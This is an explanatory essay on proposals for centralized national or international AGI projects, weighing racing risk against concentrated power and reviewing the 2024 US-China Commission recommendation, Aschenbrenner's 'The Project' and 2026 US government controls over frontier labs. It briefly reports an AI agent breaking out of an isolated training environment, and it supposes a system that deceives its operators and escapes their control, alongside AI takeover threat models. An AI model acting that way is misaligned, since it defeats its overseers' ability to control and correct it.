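# Centralized national and international AGI projects, and the risks of racing and of concentrated power

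## What is a centralized AGI project, and what counts as a catastrophe?

A centralized AGI project is a single organization that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence for a country or a group of countries, after the governments behind it have absorbed or banned its rivals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. One government directs a national project, while several governments sponsor and oversee an international one. Competing private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, currently build the leading systems.

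The idea of replacing that competition has had some official backing. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). Some people favor a single project because a developer with no competitors would have less reason to hurry past safety problems. Critics worry that only a few people would control it. Judging between these views requires forecasting what the project would do and deciding which outcomes are bad enough to count as catastrophes.

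### The technology

The definition of AGI is simple but hard to apply. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally agreed. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The benchmark's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI. For the argument about centralization, the exact threshold matters less than whether a system can do AI research.

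Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. It means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. One route to it is for AI to take over AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the researchers who build them, they can produce better systems, which do the same work faster and better. This feedback loop is called an intelligence explosion. Nobody knows how fast it would run or where it would level off. If it ran fast, a developer a few months ahead of its competitors could gain a decisive advantage, large enough to overpower all rivals, including nuclear-armed states.

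A model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights has the model without paying to train it, so a project's security depends largely on who can access one set of files.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Developers cannot simply look up what a model is trying to do, because its behavior comes from numbers adjusted in training, not from instructions written line by line. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that researchers cannot properly inspect the motivations of frontier systems and do not know how to do so even in principle. They think a solution may take decades. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, and their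 view is pessimistic by the field's standards. Even a complete solution would leave open whose goals the system serves, since an AI that faithfully carries out a dictator's orders is aligned in this sense.

### From many companies to one project

Between open competition and a single project lie many arrangements, and the United States tried or discussed several of them in 2026 alone.

At one end, governments leave private developers to decide what to build and when to release it. Barnett and Scher call this "Light-Touch" and doubt it can last, because they expect governments to step in once AI matters for weapons and national power. Self-regulation is a small step away from this. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modeled on the industry-run authority that oversees US stockbrokers, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google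 are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

In November OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with proof of safeguards before each step up. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they proposed this because, without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. In September OpenAI had halted work on its strongest models after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment, and it said the halt came "at a real competitive cost". The halt illustrates the racing problem, which shared rules would address by binding the competitors and a centralized project would address by removing them. The proposal did not specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

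Government control can grow without any change of ownership. Cameron reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) that a presidential order of June 2026 asked companies to give the US government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that the White House presented another order and an industry accord in late September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Two weeks later, Conner described the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026). The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

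Public-private partnership involves the state more deeply. In defense contracting, for instance, the state sets the requirements and pays for a system that a company builds. The state may also buy part of the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, found that President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial government ownership of AI companies. "Soft nationalization" means state control through licenses, contracts, equity stakes or orders, without taking the companies over. Some, such as the journalist Spencer Ackerman, advocate full nationalization. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he likens AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

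A project is centralized if nobody else in its territory may work at the frontier. This is different from nationalization, because a state could own several AI companies and let them compete, or it could grant one private contractor a monopoly. In the national project that Barnett and Scher describe, the US government first helps companies with security and restricts exports of AI, then becomes heavily involved in development itself. The aims are to keep powerful AI away from adversaries, chiefly China, and to build ever stronger AI, probably up to superintelligence.

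"In its territory" matters because a single American project, or a single one for the United States and its allies, would end the race among Western companies but not the race with China. Only an international project that included China could end both. People often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund together, as a model for such a project. Barnett and Scher mention a CERN-like project as one way for humanity to resume AI development after a worldwide halt. International cooperation on AI is usually much looser. For example, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a "Super Intelligence" initiative in October 2026 without proposing to build one system together. Its aims were faster scientific discovery, wider access to computing for researchers and new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence'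 push* (2026).

Some designs are hybrids. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a central project that does only safety testing and the first, broadest stage of training. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. The note also describes a system in which many companies develop AI but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. Forethought concludes that the choice between one project and several matters less than the difference between good and bad versions of each. That seems right, and it is a reason to be wary of any argument for or against "centralization" that does not specify what the project would look like.

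### Extinction, disempowerment and lost potential

People who call advanced AI a catastrophic risk often have one of three kinds of outcome in mind. The first is human extinction. The second is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future for good, either to AI systems or to other people. If AI systems gain that lasting control against human wishes, it is called an AI takeover. Barnett and Scher think a takeover would probably end in extinction, but it need not. The third is a future in which people are alive and perhaps comfortable, but humanity never achieves most of what it could have. All three involve lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that becomes practically impossible to reverse.

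Philosophers have tried to cover such outcomes with a single concept, existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom introduced the standard definition in *Existential Risks* (2002). An existential risk is one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classed a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as extremely horrible but endurable, and therefore not existential, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

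Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, which he describes as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds Ord's definition essentially equivalent to a later wording of Bostrom's. Both include unrecoverable dystopia as well as extinction. A person who cites "existential risk" in support of a national project is therefore using a term that, in its standard meaning, also covers permanent tyranny.

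Greaves also explains why catastrophe shouldn't be defined as extinction alone. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can be a concern. More importantly, some outcomes without extinction seem similarly bad. Her examples include an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world. Some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be very bad, for instance because they give no weight to the happiness of people who would never exist. She notes that even they are likely to count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe.

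A regime can be an existential catastrophe without being strictly impossible to overthrow. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out but has around a 1% chance of falling. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, this regime would have destroyed almost none of it, which is plainly the wrong conclusion. She concludes that "potential" makes sense here only as something like expected value, the value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

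### One project, two verdicts

Two narrower definitions are more useful for the dispute over centralized projects because they specify events rather than amounts of lost value. A race-focused definition includes human extinction and loss of control to AI, which become more likely when rivals rush. A concentration-focused definition also includes lasting, unaccountable rule by a few people, even if humanity survives.

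Suppose a government merges its leading AI companies into one project and forbids anyone else to train comparable models. No domestic rival is about to overtake the project, so it holds back its strongest system for a year, during which its researchers find and fix a flaw that would have led the system to deceive its operators and escape their control. The repaired system does exactly what its owners want, but its owners are a president and a handful of officials, and no court, company or opposition party has a comparable system. They use it to watch their opponents and to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. They never leave office, though everyone is alive and humans are still in charge.

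On the race-focused definition the project succeeded; it may have averted the end of humanity. On the concentration-focused definition it produced a catastrophe.

If the companies had kept competing, the flaw might have gone unnoticed and the AI might have taken over, which is a catastrophe under either definition. So someone who uses the broader definition has to weigh the danger of racing against the danger of concentrated power, while someone who uses the race-focused definition only has to consider racing.

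Bostrom's and Ord's definitions are closer to the concentration-focused one but don't match it. A small ruling group that stayed in power for centuries and left most people fairly well off would count as a catastrophe under the concentration-focused definition. Whether it also destroyed humanity's potential would depend on how much better the future could otherwise have been. Forethought thinks the loss could be large even without terror, because concentrated power would make humanity less likely to reflect together and try many different kinds of future.

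Concern about concentrated power can also favor state control. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the US president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because in both cases one person makes decisions that could harm millions. Ackerman wants to nationalize the companies because he distrusts the men who run them. If one company were going to gain a decisive advantage anyway, a public project with real oversight might spread power more widely than the market would.

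People who share a definition can still disagree because they forecast different effects. Barnett and Scher, like Forethought, count permanent authoritarian rule among the outcomes to avoid and do not favor a US national project, but their reasons and proposed alternatives differ from Forethought's. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of losing control to AI as equally high under a national project and under light-touch private development. They rate the national project worse on war and harmful lock-in, but better on misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous systems. They want a worldwide halt. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10% and guesses, with much hesitation, that several well-regulated projects would be better than one, mainly because a single project would concentrate power. It accepts that a high enough risk of AI takeover could reverse that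 conclusion.

Forethought expects that a centralized American project would prompt China to speed up, which would cancel most of the safety benefit. It acknowledges that this may be wrong, for instance if China lacks the computing power to compete. In that case the American lead would grow, and the project could slow down at the most dangerous stage. Two people who care only about extinction and loss of control could therefore disagree about whether to support the project just because they have different forecasts about China.

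## What did the US–China Commission recommend in 2024, and how was it received?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an advisory body that Congress created in October 2000 to study how economic ties with China affect American national security. Its twelve members hold hearings, take briefings and report to Congress each year, but they cannot make law or fund programs. Their *2024 Report to Congress*, dated November 19, 2024, made 32 recommendations and listed ten as the most important. The first was to create a government program to race to AGI. The second concerned the customs exemption for parcels worth less than $800. All twelve members voted for the report, which the Commission's leaders described as a bipartisan consensus.

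### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

The commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They recommended that Congress authorize and fund broad, multiyear contracts between the executive branch and the leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the top grade in the system that puts defense orders ahead of a supplier's other orders.

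The Commission defined AGI as matching or exceeding people in every cognitive domain, which is close to the usual meaning, but also as able to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. With two different standards in the definition, Congress could not have used it to tell when the program was finished.

The commissioners did not clearly ask for a centralized project either. Their recommendation would not merge the companies or stop anyone from training a rival model. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the government had also relied on contracts with industry for the atomic bomb and the moon landing.

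Kuiken describes the program as a very large public-private partnership. The recommendation's text would have let an administration create a single project by giving one contractor all the work, or pay several competing labs to go faster. The second option would have intensified the domestic race that supporters of centralization want to end. People on both sides of the later argument mostly reacted to the name "Manhattan Project", which suggests one secret national effort.

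The recommendation gives no budget beyond "associated funding", no deadline and no agency to run the program. It has no provision for testing the system, keeping it under control or deciding who may use it. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter of the commission's report that carries the recommendation, describes China's attendance at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and a closed meeting of American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. But the commissioners treat safety there as a subject for diplomacy, are dismissive of China's "surface-level engagement" with it, and don't connect it to the AI system they want the United States to build.

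### How much evidence was there of a Chinese race to AGI?

The commissioners said very little about AGI, at least in public. They devote about 25 pages of the chapter to AI but mention AGI only in the recommendation itself.

They do document a broad and expensive Chinese effort in AI. In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. By one estimate, state-led investment in the country's chip industry had passed $150 billion since 2014. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models by June 2024. The Chinese military was also buying AI, mostly for unmanned vehicles and for intelligence and surveillance, according to a sample of its 2020 contracts.

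All of this is compatible with a race to AGI, but it would also be expected of a country that wants a large AI industry and a modern army. Much of the rest of the chapter describes China as behind and partly holding itself back. The Commission cites an estimate that Chinese firms were around five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Alibaba's chairman said China was at least two years behind in AI development. Chinese regulators required companies to test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions to check that the answers were politically "safe", and the head of Baidu complained that China had too many models and was wasting computing power on them. However, some analysts thought that by mid-2024 the best Chinese models roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures, although American companies were about to surpass it.

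The chapter ends with the implications for the United States. On AI, the commissioners discuss export controls, the danger that Chinese companies rent restricted chips through the cloud, and whether open models help China catch up. They do not return to AGI, and the chapter's discussion does not prepare readers for the first recommendation, which is about AGI.

Part of the case for the proposal may have been secret, since the Commission received classified briefings during the year and can put what it learns in a classified annex. But Kuiken's account suggests that he did not base his proposal on intelligence. He recalled telling his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought.

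Kuiken's argument is for insurance, and it does not depend on showing that China is racing. It looked stronger after the Chinese company DeepSeek impressed American observers in January 2025, because the Commission's sources had estimated that Chinese models were a year or two behind. But DeepSeek was much stronger evidence of what Chinese companies could do than of what the Chinese government had decided to do. Kuiken's argument is also awkward because it would have supported the same program whatever China was doing.

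### Aschenbrenner's case for "The Project"

People in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before the Commission took up the idea, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States could set up and secure such a project. The idea reached a wider public in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. One of the essays, *The Project*, contains the fullest version of the argument that the commissioners compressed into a paragraph.

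Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce new weapons and defenses so quickly that a lead of a few months could decide a war, and he thinks the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. If so, AGI is more like nuclear weapons than the internet, and the government will treat it that way once officials understand what it is.

Aschenbrenner expects frightening demonstrations of AI, such as a system that helps novices make biological weapons, to change the mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. He compares this to the spring of 2020, when American officials played down Covid until the danger was obvious and then, within weeks, shut the country down and spent trillions of dollars. The atomic bomb followed a similar course. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt by letter in 1939, but the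 physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort began in December 1941.

So far this is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is descriptive. He spends most of the essay, though, on why the government *should* take over. He has four reasons:

- Private labs cannot protect their model weights against a determined Chinese intelligence service. Only the state can provide the vetting, monitoring and physical defense that would take, and he thinks this reason is nearly sufficient by itself.
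- No chief executive should command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction. With a private superintelligence, one might be able to overthrow the government. Elected governments, by contrast, work under courts, laws and customs that have held for a long time.
- Competing companies would hurry through the intelligence explosion. A single project with a lead over China could spend some of that lead on safety, and its leaders could make decisions faster than a regulator could.
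- Somebody has to stop hostile states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence, and that takes a government with allies.

The project he has in mind is more centralized than anything in the Commission's text. The leading labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for a vast computing cluster. He thinks this could be done without outright nationalization, through a joint venture of labs, cloud companies and government that works with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries would join in some form. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

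Each of the four reasons has a weak point, and the one in the argument about command seems to me the most serious, because Aschenbrenner raises the objection himself. He lists generals who refuse illegal orders among the checks on government, but he observes in a footnote about chief executives that a coup from inside a lab would not need the staff's cooperation, since AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of a government project whose AI had replaced most of its officers. Although he shows why a private monopoly on superintelligence would be dangerous, he doesn't show that the old checks would survive under a public one.

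He also compares the government project with only a few alternatives, mainly private labs, ordinary regulation and open release of the models. He never weighs it against a worldwide halt like the one Barnett and Scher propose. He concludes that his project is the only sane option, but he has shown only that it is the best of the few he considered.

Aschenbrenner has more doubts about a government AGI project than his reputation suggests. He calls one inevitable, but he is not confident that it would be competent and leaves open whether it will be good. He complains that hardly anyone has worked out how its checks and balances would operate. He notes that Congress knew nothing of the original Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the officials who run this one. The commissioners' recommendation includes the race with China and the Manhattan Project model, but none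 of his four reasons for putting the state in charge or his worries about what the state would do.

His forecast can soon be checked. As of December 2026, the US government has gained more say over the release of new models, but the leading American labs are still separate companies.

### Objections and replies

The press reported the recommendation as a call to beat China. The Washington Times (2024) described it as a plan for AI that would surpass anything China had created. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended it to Reuters. He said that China was racing towards AGI and that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change often shift the balance of power.

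The journalist Garrison Lovely challenged Helberg's first claim on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in almost 800 pages, all in the recommendations, and nothing to support the claim that China was racing to build it. He pointed out that China's 2017 plan set a 2030 target for the size of its AI industry that was close to ordinary market forecasts. A government that expected AGI would presumably have expected a much larger industry. He compared the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles. He added that he was not asserting that China was definitely not racing.

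Lovely also thought that the commissioners knew too little about AI. His examples are in the Commission's chapter, which refers to a product called "ChatGPT-3" that never existed and calls OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These mistakes are small, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the pages supporting the Commission's most ambitious proposal.

One reader who shared Lovely's worry about a race thought he had argued the case badly. The reader objected that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that a person can confuse the names of models and still be right that AGI would matter enormously. Lovely answered that if a commission devoted to China could not produce evidence of a race, that was fairly convincing evidence that there wasn't one. I give that less weight than he does, because the commissioners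 wrote about chips, cloud computing, data and military purchasing, and it isn't clear that they looked for an AGI program. But they were calling for a wartime program, so they should have given evidence that China was in the race, and Lovely was right that they didn't.

The reaction among people who work on AI safety was closer to dismay. Some noted that the commissioners had chosen the Manhattan Project as their model rather than Apollo, which was peaceful and open to public view. Others found no mention of AI safety, alignment or evaluation in the recommendations. One blamed the safety community itself, because Aschenbrenner had come out of it and influential people had read him. Another commenter disagreed with the critics and thought that, AI risk aside, the government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognized that AGI was possible.

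In February 2025, Axios asked the commissioners whether they had considered that humans might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one, though he accepted that the country would have to confront risks "along the way". His reply addresses which government should own an AGI, but not the case in which no government can control it, which is the only case that the race-focused definition of catastrophe covers. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair, did not think that the Trump administration was "completely allergic" to regulation, and said that complacency about China would worry him more.

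A month later, Eric Schmidt (former head of Google), Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) and Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety) argued that the United States should not pursue AGI through a Manhattan Project, although all three were concerned about China. Fortune (2025) reported that they feared such a push would backfire and preferred deterrence, transparency and international cooperation.

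### "Manhattan Project 2" and the Genesis Mission

Kuiken and Schriver were still circulating the report among lawmakers and officials when they spoke to Axios. Congress was busy with a budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. The executive branch took up the wartime comparison sooner than Congress did.

On February 28, 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which dates from the original Manhattan Project. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said, according to the radio station WPLN, and he added that the United States had to win this race as it had won the first. His department was there to promote nuclear energy, largely to power AI, and to hold an event with more than 1,000 of its scientists and OpenAI employees, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Department of Energy's *Secretary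 Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025) describes the event as an AI collaboration session. The occasion was more modest than the Commission's proposal, and Wright's remark was not clearly an endorsement of it.

Nine months later, on November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). It opens by placing the United States in a race for "global technology dominance" in AI. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the administration calling the mission "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that members of the administration also likened its scale to the Apollo program.

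The mission's goal is different from the Commission's. The Department of Energy (2025), which leads the mission, wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive, and their work to have twice the impact, within ten years. It plans to build a computing platform around the federal government's scientific datasets. The platform would be used to train AI models for science and run AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, as COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’* explains. Agents that automate research could also speed up the development of AI, so the two goals are related. But the mission could succeed completely, for example by producing better batteries and new drugs, without anyone building an AGI.

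Like the Commission's proposal, the Genesis Mission is presented as part of a race with China, is compared to a wartime effort, and gives a federal department a large role in AI. But the government is setting out to build something different, and the mission began with a presidential order, while the commissioners wanted an act of Congress. It is even less like Aschenbrenner's Project. Despite its name, it is not the start of a centralized American AGI project, because the leading labs do not have to merge or hand over their most advanced work.

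## How can a government take control of AGI development?

A government can control much of what an AI company does without owning it. Depending on the instrument, it can obtain information, veto decisions, direct the work, take profits or own the company. Centralization requires reducing the number of organizations at the frontier, which only some instruments do. The instruments are listed here from weakest to strongest, and in 2026 the US government used, threatened or discussed most of them.

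| Instrument | What the government gains | Legal basis in the United States | What could stop it | Does it centralize development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Direction of the systems it buys | Contracts and purchasing law | A company's refusal, or a lawsuit | No |
| Security mandates | Safer model weights, some information | Contract terms; a general rule would probably need a new law | Congress | No |
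| Pre-release testing | Information | A presidential order, with voluntary participation | A company's refusal | No |
| Licensing | A veto | No clear statute | Courts or Congress | Only if it covers training |
| Export-control orders | A veto over who gets access | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Courts, if access is not an export | No |
| Equity stakes | Profit, and votes if the stake is large | Spending laws | Congress, which controls the money | Only with control of several labs |
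| Compulsory contracts | Direction | Defense Production Act | Courts, or expiry of the act | Possibly, through chips |
| Ownership | Possession | A new act of Congress | Congress, or the cost of compensation | Only if rival labs merge or close |

### Buying, securing and testing

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On February 24 Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, unless Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave way by that Friday (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). When the deadline came, according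 to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped that threat and instead took the more dramatic step of designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which the law firm Jones Walker calls a procurement blacklist.

Anthropic refused, and the dispute went to the federal courts. A buyer can direct only the systems it buys, and a company willing to lose the business can say no. But other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, so Anthropic was isolated.

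A security mandate would also bind companies that don't sell to the government. The United States has not imposed one, but in a June 5 memorandum, Trump told defense, energy and intelligence officials to help industry secure its data centers and AI technology. The help could include shared information, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

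Three days earlier, Trump had signed the order on pre-release assessment, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with officials. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

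Formally, the order gave the government only information, and only from willing companies. The Congressional Research Service warns that developers might decline to take part, that officials might define the covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. The order is also poorly suited to preventing catastrophe under the race-focused definition. A test of hacking ability cannot show whether a model would deceive its operators, and a review shortly before release does little to prevent haste during training.

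### The June directive

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff, use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards for general use, while Mythos has some of them lifted and went to a limited group. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

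Officials feared that hostile users could get around Fable's safeguards and use it for hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow method. It said the flaws found that way were minor and that other public models could find them too. According to press reports, Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models. S&P Global reports that the undersecretary in charge of export controls would not confirm this, and told members of Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

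Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a single company that it needs an export license. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, none had been nearly as broad. Lutnick cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That regulation covers only a few countries, which makes it a strange basis for excluding every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for this.

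It is also doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it, since a user receives answers to prompts but never the weights. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that it had none. The department could argue that foreign labs copy a model's abilities by training their own systems on its answers. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive. Engineers can also work out a program's source code, with much effort, from the version that computers run, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

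The courts had little time to rule on the matter. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos. He told the company in a June 30 letter that it no longer needed a license for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

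Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns, as Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The government had therefore obtained the early access that the June 2 order had left optional from at least one leading developer.

The directive mainly restricted release, but for two weeks it also made it illegal for Anthropic's foreign employees to use the company's best models. If researchers depend on such models to build the next ones, such an order could slow a company's development even if it doesn't mention training.

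### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it released the model on June 26 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a broad launch by July 8. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, in August officials finished the framework that the June order had called for, but they have not published it. Conner's questions about the framework include whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

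In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them, all without explicit authority from Congress. The description seems fair, since two leading developers withheld finished models because officials wanted them to. But an ordinary license comes with published criteria and usually a right of appeal, so companies have less protection under this system than they would under an openly mandatory one.

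Secrecy matters most under the definition that focuses on concentration of power. Conner imagines an administration that treats the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election, or that delays a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either one.

Conner wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict AI models, with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set by statute. In July, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky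 Systems*. After large Democratic gains in the November elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to expect more oversight from Congress.

A court could reject unofficial licensing because Congress never clearly authorized it, or because it violates free speech. If a model's software or answers count as protected speech, even a proper licensing law would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts.

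None of this centralizes development, because a lab barred from releasing a model can still train a better one and use it internally. Requiring a license to *train*, as in Forethought's design for several companies, could centralize development. If the central body approved only one applicant, it would create a centralized project without buying anything.

### Shares in the companies

The second Trump administration has bought shares in American companies as part of its industrial strategy, whereas earlier administrations relied more on grants and loans. Gillman describes the practice in *House Defense Production Act Reauthorization Bill Includes Limits on Equity Investments* (2026) and notes that Congress is considering how to define it. The discussion extended to AI in 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly floated a federal stake of 5% and Senator Sanders proposed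 50%.

A government that owned 5% of a company would share in the profits but could usually be outvoted. With 50%, it could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders and, with enough seats on the board, could direct the company. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May, 5% of that company alone was worth about $48 billion and 50% about $480 billion. The Pentagon's total request for Defense Production Act programs in 2027 was about $30 billion. Either the companies would have to give the shares away or Congress would have to fund the purchase.

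A government could weaken the race between AGI labs by taking large ownership stakes in them, though the labs would remain separate. If it owned half of each lab, its losses on one would offset much of its gains on another, so it would have less reason to want any lab to rush. It would also have a conflict of interest, because its officials are supposed to hold back dangerous models and it would profit from those models.

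### Compulsory contracts and control of chips

The Defense Production Act contains several powers of very different strength. President Biden used its information-gathering provisions in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which allows the president to do three things:

- put the government's orders ahead of a company's other orders, which agencies do routinely and which is how the "DX" rating in the US-China Commission's proposal works;
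- require a company to accept a contract;
- allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks national defense requires.

According to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026), Trump said in September that the act and other existing laws already let him rein in AI, but experts warned that nobody had tested them on frontier models. Rozenshtein thinks much depends on whether the government demands an existing product or a new one. A demand for faster access to Claude is clearly for an existing product. A demand for Claude without the contract's limits on weapons and surveillance is arguable either way. A retrained Claude with its safeguards removed looks like a new product, and forcing Anthropic to make it would also raise free-speech questions. By the same reasoning, an order to build an AGI to the government's specifications would have a weak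 legal basis, so the act is better suited to obtaining a lab's current models than to running its research.

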